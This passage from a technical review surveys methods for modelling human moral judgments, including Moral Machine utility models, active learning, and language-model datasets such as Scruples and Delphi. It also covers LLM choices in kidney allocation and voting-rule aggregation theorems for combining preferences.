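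The hierarchical model assumes that weights follow a normal distribution. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. They simulated Moral Machine visitors with known weights, some normally distributed and some skewed. The hierarchical model beat separate maximum-likelihood models in every case, even when the weights were skewed, though they gave it the group's true average and covariances. In the skewed cases, a neural network trained on up to 2,000 people did better than the hierarchical model.

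The network achieved this without using any answers from the people it was predicting. Its accuracy did not improve significantly when Wiedeman and colleagues adjusted it with eight answers from the person being predicted. Much of the accuracy of a model fitted to eight or fourteen answers from one person may therefore come from what it has learned about everybody else. That is fine for predicting a typical choice, but it makes the model a questionable substitute for that person in a vote.

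Researchers can also get more from the same number of answers by modeling groups instead of individuals, or by recording how long people take to answer. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) follows Kim and colleagues but gives each country, rather than each person, a list of 24 weights. In 22,451 judgments by American visitors, Kim and colleagues found that people answered faster when the model's prediction of their choice was more certain. They suggest that a quick answer could therefore be evidence of a large difference in value, though they did not build this into the model.

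### What millions of answers can show

A model of the whole crowd has plenty of data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, extended their earlier comparison to 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. When they trained on small samples, simple utility models did well and a neural network did badly. With larger samples, the simple models hardly improved, while the network kept improving and eventually overtook them, predicting 76.8% of held-out decisions compared with 75.6% for the best simple model, which had 22 weights.

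As in their earlier work, Agrawal and colleagues then used the network to find what the simple model had missed. Once the network has enough data to be reliable, comparing the simple model with it works better than comparing the model with the raw data, where the largest disagreements may come from faulty data. In the most extreme case, a car is heading for four humans, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 participants, 99.4% chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did so, and the network predicted 17%. A gap that large can't be ordinary chance, so something had probably gone wrong with the records for that dilemma.

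Over four rounds, they added features to the simple model until it also reached 76.8%. Three of the patterns they found were specific enough to test in new experiments on Mechanical Turk, with the predictions registered in advance:

- **Criminals lose some of the protection that other humans get.** When the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals 11 to 28 percentage points less often than other people.
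- **Children get less blame for crossing illegally.** The penalty was smaller for a child alone than for a child with an adult. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant.
- **Without a signal, people give the benefit of the doubt unequally.** If the car was heading for a man rather than a woman, or a large person rather than an athlete, participants treated that person almost as if they were crossing illegally. All four predicted differences were significant.

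A model of a single Life Jacket respondent could not have revealed patterns this subtle. The Moral Machine network learned from about 12 million decisions, roughly 4,000 for each of its 3,000 or so adjustable numbers. A network fitted to one Life Jacket respondent learned from about 24 comparisons, often fewer than one per adjustable number. Mohsin and colleagues used only one or two hidden layers because they had so few features and answers.

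A simple model makes some mistakes because it lacks the right terms, and more data won't correct them. A flexible model can learn those terms, but with little data it also learns random patterns in the sample. On the Life Jacket answers, this overfitting seems to cancel out most of the benefit of flexibility. Training one network on all 20,190 comparisons would reduce the overfitting, but the network would describe the average respondent unless it also received information about each person.

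Even unlimited data would not make a crowd model accurate for everyone. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that predicting the majority's choice in every dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time. That figure is probably slightly high, because they used the same answers to find the majority and to test the prediction. The other fifth of decisions went against the majority, and predicting those requires knowing something about the person.

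### Choosing the next question

Randomly chosen questions waste some of a respondent's time, because many of the answers are predictable. Active learning tries to avoid this by using the answers so far to choose the most informative next question.

Choosing the questions carefully can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose a perfectly consistent respondent follows a lexicographic rule over seven features. Seven questions, each about passengers who differ in only one feature, show the preferred direction for every feature. The researcher can then learn which of two features matters more by asking about passengers who differ only in those two, with each passenger better on one. An efficient sorting method ranks all seven features with at most thirteen such comparisons. Twenty answers are therefore enough to identify the exact rule, whereas the formula for random questions gave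 164 for a rule that is only 90% accurate. No method can guarantee success with fewer than twenty, because nineteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 524,288 rules, and there are more possible rules than that.

However, one careless answer could put a feature in the wrong place, and later questions might never reveal the mistake. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated such problems and compared random questions with two active-learning methods. A Bayesian method tracks which weights are still plausible and chooses the question that should narrow them down most. A simpler "version-space" method fits a boundary between the two possible answers and chooses the pair closest to it. The simulated people compared options with 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers tested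 each fitted model on 1,000 further comparisons.

When people had stable linear preferences, both methods beat random questions. The results were more mixed when preferences changed partway through, for example when someone began to consider only one feature to save effort. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered well. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they kept choosing questions based on outdated answers. This worry is realistic, since Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney study in which many participants' weights varied from session to session.

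Active learning also helped less when the model did not match how people made decisions. The researchers fitted linear models to simulated people who used decision trees, let one feature change the importance of another, or relied on facts missing from the data. Active learning still helped when the mismatch was small, such as a few interactions among many features. When the mismatch was large, it was about as accurate as asking random questions, and for decision trees with few features it was sometimes less accurate.

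The effect of noise depended on where it came from. If people had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing the totals, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise, but the version-space method did not. If people's weights varied from one question to the next, in most cases neither method did better than random questions.

These results come from simulations, and Keswani and colleagues say that confirming them would take a study in which real people answer both kinds of question. They suggest precautions, such as ignoring or giving less weight to the first few answers if preferences are likely to settle during the survey. But a researcher has to know which problem to expect, which may require a pilot survey with random questions. Random questions are also safer for a shared dataset like Life Jacket, on which researchers want to compare many kinds of model, because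 questions chosen to inform one model may be much less useful for another.

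## Training on dilemmas written in ordinary language

The models described so far learn from a table of features that someone has to choose in advance. But people usually describe moral problems in sentences, and the judgment may depend on a detail that no designer would have listed. In one story on Reddit, the author sees a salesperson in an insurance company uniform at the door, says "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor can speak, and shuts the door. A friend thinks this was rude. All seven readers who voted on the story sided with the author, which a table of ages and incomes would not help predict.

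### From sentences to numbers

To train on prose, a researcher starts with a language model, a neural network that has already learned from a huge amount of text. The model converts each description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which replaces the feature list. Descriptions with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. For a choice between two actions, the researcher can subtract one embedding from the other and fit a weight to each number in the result, as in the utility models for passengers. The researcher can also fine-tune the language model, which means training it further on the moral judgments so that its internal weights change too.

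An embedding spreads a fact such as "broke a promise" or "was provoked" across many numbers, so a reader can't interpret the fitted weights one by one. There are also far more weights to fit, sometimes thousands. The writer of the text, rather than the researcher, now chooses which facts to include, and someone describing their own quarrel has reasons to leave things out.

The label can be a verdict on one act, a choice between two actions, or the share of people who gave each answer.

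### Who is in the wrong?

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collects 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Readers vote by writing an abbreviation in a comment, and a program extracted 626,714 votes from direct replies to the stories. In one sample, 54% of votes blamed the other person, 30% blamed the story's author, 9% blamed nobody, 5% blamed everybody and 2% asked for more information. The task is to predict how the votes on a story divide. Half the stories have eight votes or fewer, so the observed split is often a rough estimate of the whole forum's opinion.

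The dataset also has 10,000 pairs of short descriptions of actions, taken from the story titles and matched at random. For each pair, five Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical action. In one example, all five judged it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

Lourie and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on both tasks. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and here weight rare and common labels equally.

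| | Stories | Action pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, the best language model tested | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Human | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The last row gives the estimated score of an imaginary predictor that knows exactly what share of people would give each answer. Even this predictor scores well below 1, because people disagree.

RoBERTa nearly matched people on the pairs but did badly on the stories. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the model had learned many of the basic judgments and struggled with the stories mainly because their narratives are complicated. That is plausible, but the wording of the pairs also helps predict the answer. A simple method that looks only at words and short phrases scored 0.64 on them. For example, "ruining" something was the worse action in 92 of its 110 appearances.

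### When people split sixty to forty

Suppose 100 people read a story, and 60 blame the author while 40 blame the other person. A researcher who keeps only the majority label records "author", just as if all 100 had agreed. A model trained on such labels learns whom the majority usually blames, but its training doesn't reward it for recognising when readers were closely divided.

The loss function, which measures how bad a prediction is during training, makes the difference clear. Let *p* be the predicted share of people who blame the author. With the majority label, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is −ln *p*, which keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. With the full split, it is

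*L*(*p*) = −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this function, −0.6/*p* + 0.4/(1 − *p*), is zero at *p* = 0.6, so the best prediction is the true share.

| Predicted share | Loss with majority label | Loss with full split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

A prediction of 0.99 is almost perfect when scored against the majority label but terrible when scored against the full split of judgments. Accuracy doesn't distinguish it from a prediction of 0.60, since both pick the author. The majority label suits questions with one right answer, where dissenting labels are mostly mistakes. If the disagreement is real, the full split is the better target.

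A prediction of 60% can mean that people will very likely split about 60 to 40, or that they will be nearly unanimous, with a 60% chance that they blame the author. To separate these cases, Lourie and colleagues replaced the usual output with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible splits. For two answers, it needs two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. The expected share for the first answer is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and a larger total means more confidence in that share. The values 60 and 40 predict a split probably within about five points of 60–40, while 0.6 and 0.4 have the same average but put most of the probability near the two extremes. The matching loss, Dirichlet-multinomial, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual vote counts.

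The choice of loss made only a modest difference. On the stories, training RoBERTa on splits instead of majority labels reduced its cross-entropy from 1.043 to 1.027, and the best possible value was about 0.735. The Dirichlet version matched ordinary training on the splits at 1.027, so its advantage is that it can express more.

### ETHICS and Delphi

The ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, avoids close calls by design. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes its scenarios as "clear cut" and partly crowd-sourced, with labels from Mechanical Turk workers. Each label marks a scenario as ethical or unethical under one of five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism or deontology (the ethics of duty). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-3 and models based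 on BERT, an earlier language model, showed some promise at predicting these labels. Majority labels do little harm on questions where nearly everyone agrees, but a good score on those questions is weak evidence that a model can predict judgments on harder ones.

Delphi is more ambitious, answering almost any short description or question with a verdict of a few words. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025) built it by fine-tuning a language model with 11 billion weights on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million crowd judgments. An earlier account of the project, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), explains that the team took all of the judgments from existing datasets and kept them as the crowd workers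 gave them. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry and 21,000 from ETHICS. The 2021 version also learned to compare two actions, using the pairs from Scruples.

Delphi matched the crowd's label on 92.8% of held-out examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models cannot fully predict human moral judgment from general training alone. However, the comparison favours Delphi because GPT-4 had no examples in its prompt. GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training data, which is fewer than 2,000 judgments. Part of its lead probably comes from learning what kind of answer these crowd workers give, which is much easier than learning moral judgment.

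Delphi's public website, launched in October 2021, quickly attracted criticism. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also got it to output racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts. The site added a disclaimer within days and later required users to accept terms before using it.

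Talat and colleagues argue that bad outputs are not the only problem with such models, which they call "unsafe at any accuracy". They point out that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, "It's bad", is health advice. The short descriptions also leave out context that can change people's judgments. Their main objection is that an average of opinions cannot replace ethics, which develops through debate and dissent. They also argue that a system that outputs moral verdicts is prescriptive, even if its designers call it descriptive.

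Jiang and colleagues respond to some of this in their 2025 paper. They present Delphi as a predictor of what its American, mostly white and educated crowd workers would say, and they release the judgments without necessarily endorsing them. They include social conventions on purpose, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between conventions and morality. They accept that a model trained on a crowd inherits the crowd's prejudices. As a remedy, they propose adding top-down constraints to what Delphi learns from examples, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted general principles and particular judgments to correct each other.

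This is a reasonable defence of Delphi as a research instrument but a weaker defence of the website, because Delphi outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most of our respondents would call this wrong".

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2022 study of cases where breaking a rule might be acceptable. The model predicted people's judgments better when prompted to write out intermediate reasoning than when asked directly for a verdict.

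### Weights to words

Delphi predicts a crowd's verdict. Modelling one person's preferences from prose is harder, because a few answers leave thousands of weights undetermined, and most of the explanations that fit are implausible. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student likes small classes, not names early in the alphabet. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to raw features lacks the background knowledge to favour the first explanation.

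Their method, weights to words, gets the common sense from a language model. They applied it in four steps to DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral problems.

1. **Collect reasons.** They sampled 100 pairs of actions, some similar and some very different, and had a language model write five reasons for choosing each action. That makes 1,000 reasons.
2. **Condense them.** The language model grouped the reasons into themes and turned the themes into named dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends. "Privacy", for example, runs from actions that involve public exposure to actions that preserve personal boundaries. The researchers kept the ten dimensions that captured the most variation between actions.
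3. **Score the actions.** For each dimension, the language model judged which of two actions ranked higher, with about thirty comparisons per action. It made each comparison twice with the order swapped, and the researchers discarded inconsistent results. A Bradley-Terry model turned the remaining comparisons into scores.
4. **Link the scores to the embedding.** Each action's embedding has 4,096 numbers. A regression found the weighted sum of these numbers that best reproduced the scores on each dimension, so that any new action can be placed on all ten.

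A second Bradley-Terry model then predicts a person's choices with ten weights instead of 4,096. Because the dimensions have names, people can also correct the model. After a choice, the screen shows statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and the participant can reject the ones that are wrong. The corrections give a second estimate of the person's weights, written θ̄. The final weights θ minimise

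−Σ log *P*(each choice) + (λ/2) Σ θₖ² + (μ/2) Σ (θₖ − θ̄ₖ)²

The first two terms are the usual fit with a penalty for large weights. The last term pulls the weights towards the participant's corrections, with strength μ. It works like the prior in a hierarchical model, but its centre comes from the participant's own statements rather than from the rest of the group.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people from Prolific, who were each asked twenty times, "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" One group only made choices. The other two groups also saw three statements after each choice. One of these groups could keep or delete each statement, and the other could move each statement to any of five levels, from "downplay" to "prioritize". The table shows the gain in held-out accuracy, in percentage points. For the first column of results, the researchers chose λ, μ and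 the scale for the corrections using other participants' data. The second column uses the settings used during the experiment.

| Group | What the gain compares | Tuned settings | Live settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only (153 people) | ten named dimensions against ten random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 |
| Keep or delete (146) | corrections against no corrections | +4.5 | +1.8 |
| Five levels (151) | corrections against no corrections | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |

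Corrections helped most when the model had few choices to learn from, and the benefit shrank as choices accumulated.

In simulations of the same procedure with fifty artificial participants per group, accuracy in the choices-only group was 52.2% with random directions and 58.7% with the named dimensions. In the keep-or-delete group, corrections raised accuracy from 59.0% to 62.7%. After twenty noisy choices, a model's predictions are still closer to chance than to reliable. A personal model is still worth the effort because people differ on these dilemmas. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 of them, and any two agreed on the better action only 65% to 69% of the time, although they almost always agreed on what would be best for the person described.

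Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried a stronger baseline than random directions, using the ten directions along which the embeddings vary most, regardless of their meaning. These did much better than random ones. The named dimensions did slightly better still on dilemmas and equally well on films, which were the subject of a parallel experiment. The main benefit of naming the dimensions is therefore that people can read and correct them, with little or no loss of accuracy.

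The ten dimensions are moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and structure. None is about harm or fairness, which is odd for a list of moral considerations. "Moral integrity" also nearly restates the question, so learning that someone values it explains little about their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit the language model's biases and that they did not check the dimensions against an outside classification.

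People's approval of a profile isn't a good test either. In the film experiment, accuracy did not improve when participants kept or deleted statements (a change of −0.7 points), yet they clearly preferred the profiles that used their corrections.

### Asking a language model directly

Researchers can also skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model what it would choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared their choices with those of 289 people from an earlier kidney survey. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or often, and were healthy or in remission from skin cancer, which makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs.

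All the models agreed with people about which two kinds of patient should come first and which two last. In the middle of the ranking, people tended to put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the opposite. People also made exceptions, sometimes favouring an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, as a lexicographic rule with age at the top would.

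The models' answers also varied far less than people's. In another set of 14 kidney scenarios, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models tested on the same set, although each model answered the whole set sixty times. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as a third option, people used it in most scenarios and the models rarely did. The researchers argue that a hospital would probably consult one system repeatedly, so that system's spread of answers is what counts, even if a single model shouldn't be expected to vary like a crowd.

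The persona study by Kim and colleagues suggests that assigning the model a persona, such as "a conservative person", doesn't restore the variety well. Political identities had a large effect on Moral Machine answers, but personas didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of the people they described. The study measured nine preferences, such as the one for sparing the young, and calculated the distance between a model's preferences and people's. GPT-4o's distance from people in general was 0.85 without a persona, while its distance from real progressives was 1.16 with a progressive persona. Eight of GPT-4o's fourteen personas matched their groups less closely than the default matched people in general. GPT-3.5 started further away, at 1.02, and improved with thirteen of the fourteen personas.

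Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested predictions of the spread more broadly, with 45 models and 20 datasets that include the Moral Machine. The score compares a model's predicted distribution with an even split across all the answers:

*S* = 100 × (1 − distance from the model's prediction to the human answers / distance from an even split to the human answers)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0. With two answers, the distance is the difference in the share choosing the first. If people split 60–40, predicting an even split is off by 0.1. A prediction of 70–30 is also off by 0.1, so it also scores 0. A prediction of 90–10 is off by 0.3 and scores −200, even though it has the right majority. To avoid such extreme scores on close questions, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset.

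The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning before the answer made almost no difference. Scores were lower on choices such as Moral Machine dilemmas than on ordinary opinion questions. They also fell when models had to predict the answers of a particular group, especially groups defined by how religious they are.

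Hu and colleagues also compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but lowered them where people were most divided. Tuning stopped helping at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. For a question with two answers, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24. A 60–40 question has an entropy of 0.97, well inside the range where tuning lowers scores. Their explanation is that instruction tuning rewards a model for concentrating on one good answer, while text prediction rewards it for covering everything people might write.

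All of these models are now several generations old. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, included some newer models, but only ones with public weights that are small by current standards. They asked which of two Moral Machine characters should be sacrificed and fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which allows one set of choices to reflect several rankings. Human choices divided into three patterns. The main one, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors doctors, executives and other high-status people over children and pregnant women.

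Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in 2026, showed a single pattern that resembled the main human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68, and nothing like the 26% pattern. Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model, matched neither. The newer model is better at predicting what most people say but misses a large minority. Other models showed several patterns, but variety alone doesn't make a model representative. Some of them also showed several patterns when comparing the populations of American cities, because of confusion about particular cities rather than a difference in values.

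### Fine-tuning on people's choices

A modest amount of training on human answers can correct much of the mismatch in priorities. Dickerson and colleagues used data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients, choosing which one should get a kidney. They fine-tuned four small language models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last 10.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | With a coin-flip option, before | With a coin-flip option, after |
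|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B (best of the four) | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |

The language model gained almost 19 points on the two-way choice, which only brought it level with a decision tree. This is unsurprising, since each patient had just three features, which the tree could use directly. A language model's knowledge should matter more when the facts come in prose. The prompt also included no information about who was answering, so the model learned one set of priorities for all 132 people and could not predict their disagreements.

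Fine-tuning taught the models to flip coins, but often not in the same cases as people. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen to. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that training models to match the whole distribution of human choices might work better than training them to match single answers.

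Fine-tuning can also instil moral preferences without any human answers. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) calculated the best moves for two imaginary players in simple economic games, then trained a copy of GPT-4o on each player's moves. One player cares only about its own payoff, while the other also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The training also affected the models' answers to questions about driverless cars. Both models approved of cars that save the most lives, but the self-interested one became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it, while the moral one gave the same answer whoever the passengers were. This is another top-down approach, using a formula instead of a written rule, and it produces more consistent behaviour than a crowd's answers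 could. However, the training data can't be used to determine whether people would accept the formula.

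## Combining many people into one decision

A hospital with one spare kidney has to choose one recipient, even if survey respondents disagree about who should get it. A researcher can model each respondent's preferences and treat the models' predictions as votes, but then has to choose a voting rule, and that choice can change who gets the kidney.

### One set of rankings, three winners

In this invented example, seven respondents rank four passengers.

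| Respondents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | A, C, B, D |
| 2 | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, B, A, D |

Plurality counts how many people rank each passenger first. The Borda count gives a passenger three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Copeland's rule compares the passengers in pairs and gives each a point for every other passenger they beat by majority.

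| Passenger | First places | Borda points | Copeland points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **3** | 11 | 1 |
| B | 2 | **14** | 2 |
| C | 2 | 12 | **3** |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A wins under plurality, although four of the seven respondents rank A third or last. B wins under Borda, and nobody ranks B last. C wins under Copeland because C beats each of the others by four votes to three, but winning by seven to zero would not raise C's Copeland score.

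The Borda result also depends on D, who has no chance of winning. Without D, C gets 8 points, B gets 7 and A gets 6. Three respondents had ranked D between B and C, which gave B an extra point over C from each of them. A car that used the Borda count could therefore switch from sparing B to sparing C because D had left the road.

### Collect, learn, average, decide

Noothigattu and colleagues avoid choosing between the rules by changing what they apply the rules to. Their procedure for the Moral Machine has four steps.

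1. **Collect.** Each voter compares pairs of outcomes.
2. **Learn.** A computer fits a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each voter's answers, which gives 1.3 million lists of 23 weights.
3. **Average.** The computer adds up the lists and divides by the number of voters, which leaves one list.
4. **Decide.** In a crash, the car scores each possible outcome with the averaged weights and picks the highest score.

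Averaging the 1.3 million models in advance lets a car act within a split second, which is too little time to evaluate each model separately.

Ideally, the single model would produce the same mix of rankings as all the voters' models together. Noothigattu and colleagues saw no straightforward way to find such a model, so they matched values (scores plus random errors) instead. The average value of an outcome *x* over all *N* voters follows a normal distribution with mean β̄ · *x*, where β̄ is the list of averaged weights, and variance 1/(2*N*). They then looked for the single list β whose values have the closest distribution to this one, using a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The only part of the divergence that depends on β is

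(β̄ · *x* − β · *x*)²

which is zero when β equals β̄. The averaged weights are therefore the best choice for every outcome at once.

This calculation discards information about disagreement at the start. If half the voters score an outcome 5 and the other half score it −5, the average is close to 0, just as it would be if nobody cared about the outcome.

### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Noothigattu and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the fourth step to voting. It covers every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all alternatives alike, and never makes an alternative lose because some voters moved it up. Plurality, Borda and Copeland are examples. If the rankings come from a single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model, the alternative with the highest score in that model wins or ties for first under every such rule.

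The proof compares each ranking with its mirror image, in which two alternatives have traded places. Take the three passengers from the discussion of utility models, with scores of 0.5 for B, 0.3 for A and −0.8 for C. The Plackett-Luce model gives these probabilities:

| B above A | Probability | A and B swapped | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 0.36 | A, B, C | 0.31 |
| B, C, A | 0.12 | A, C, B | 0.08 |
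| C, B, A | 0.07 | C, A, B | 0.06 |

In every row, the ranking with B above A is more likely than the same ranking with A and B swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues call this swap dominance, and they show that in both models an alternative with a higher score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. For normal errors, this follows from comparing two sums. If *u*₁ is the larger of two values and *s*(B) the larger of two scores, then *u*₁*s*(B) + *u*₂*s*(A) is at least as large as *u*₁*s*(A) + *u*₂*s*(B), and the pairing with the larger sum is more probable.

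Suppose a rule accepted A but rejected B. We can shift probability from the left side of the table to the right until the two sides have exchanged their figures. Each shift only moves A up and B down, so the rule must still accept A and reject B. But the new table is the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats alternatives alike must now accept B, which is a contradiction. Any rule that accepts A therefore also accepts B, and by the same argument, so does any rule that accepts C. Since the rule has to accept at least one alternative, it accepts B.

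The seven rankings in the first example don't have this property. Two respondents gave the ranking A, C, B, D and nobody gave A, B, C, D, which favours C over B. But two gave B, D, C, A and nobody gave C, D, B, A, which favours B over C. Neither B nor C dominates the other, so reasonable rules can disagree.

A second theorem shows that removing losing alternatives never changes the winner if the rankings come from one of these two models and the voting rule is Borda or Copeland.

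### How close the average comes to a vote

Noothigattu and colleagues measured how much averaging loses by comparing it with a Borda vote among the individual models on 3,000 test dilemmas. Using all 1.3 million models would have taken too long, so they repeatedly picked a voter at random and drew a ranking from that voter's model. The two methods gave the same winner in 98.2% of dilemmas with two alternatives and 95.1% of those with ten.

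The 98.2% figure compares the averaged model with a vote predicted by the individual models. Nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test dilemmas, so the figure doesn't measure errors from fitting each model to about 14 answers. It shows that averaging the models added little further error on this data. In simulations with known weights and five alternatives, averaging agreed with the vote in up to 93.9% of cases.

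### Where the average and the majority part

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the averaged model picks the same winner as the voters would. For example, suppose two voters have weights (1, 0) and a third has weights (0, 5), and they are choosing between outcome X, with features (1, 0), and outcome Y, with features (0, 1). Two of the three voters prefer X, but the averaged weights are (2/3, 5/3), so the averaged model picks Y.

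| | Score of X | Score of Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 5 | almost 0 |
| Average of the three chances | | | 0.56 |
| Averaged weights (0.67, 1.67) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.16 |

Two of the three voters prefer X, and the individual models taken together choose X 56% of the time, but the model with averaged weights picks Y. The theorem still holds because it covers only rankings that the averaged model generates, and in those Y wins under every reasonable rule.

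The result of this example depends on the form of the errors. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the three voters' chances of choosing X average 0.49, so the individual models would also put Y narrowly ahead, even though two of the three voters still lean towards X.

One reply is that Y is the right answer. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that averaged weights maximise total welfare if each person's score measures how much that person benefits. Here Y is worth 5 in total and X only 2. They appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a social preference satisfies some standard axioms, including indifference whenever every individual is indifferent, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

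This reply works only if a fitted weight of 5 means five times as much benefit as a fitted weight of 1, and there is little reason to think it does. The Thurstone-Mosteller model assumes that everyone's errors have the same spread, so it gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently. Voter 3 may care intensely about the second feature, or may just have answered more carefully than the other two. A voter whose few answers all happen to fit one rule can also get enormous weights if the fitting doesn't penalise large weights.

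Rescaling every list of weights to length one would remove this advantage. Voter 3's weights become (0, 1), the average becomes (0.67, 0.33), and X wins. But someone who really has much more at stake would then no longer count for more.

### Predicted and real votes for the life jacket

Mohsin and colleagues could compare predicted votes with real ones on the 29 shared scenarios of the Life Jacket survey. The table shows the share of these scenarios in which both votes had the same winner, with the number in brackets.

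| Model | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Lex Learning | 0.52 (15) | 0.59 (17) |
| Decision trees | 0.34 (10) | 0.55 (16) |
| Logistic regression | 0.62 (18) | 0.38 (11) |
| Neural networks, one or two hidden layers | 0.38 (11) | 0.62 (18) |

Twenty-eight of the scenarios have three passengers, so guessing would get nearly ten right. Mohsin and colleagues describe their results as considerably better than random guesses, but only some of the results are. Guessing would produce 18 correct winners only about once in 700 tries, but 10 or 11 is a typical score for guessing.

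Twenty-nine scenarios are too few to show much more than that. Even the best and worst scores have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, about 44% to 77% and about 20% to 53%. A researcher would need nearly 800 scenarios per model to distinguish 55% accuracy from 62%. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that most models predict Borda winners more easily. But logistic regression did far better with plurality, while the neural networks did far better with Borda. There is no obvious reason for the reversal, which may well be due to chance.

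Every model got the Titanic scenario right under both rules. Mohsin and colleagues think this may be because the errors of the 673 people who ranked the passengers cancelled out. That is plausible, but it's one scenario, and it may have been an easy one.

### Kidneys and food donations

Some patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a match. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several sets tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used moral judgments to break these ties.

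Their 289 respondents compared eight simplified patient profiles, and the researchers estimated one weight for each. If two profiles have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, a random respondent prefers the first with probability *w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₂). When sets of swaps tie, the algorithm picks the one whose patients have the largest total weight.

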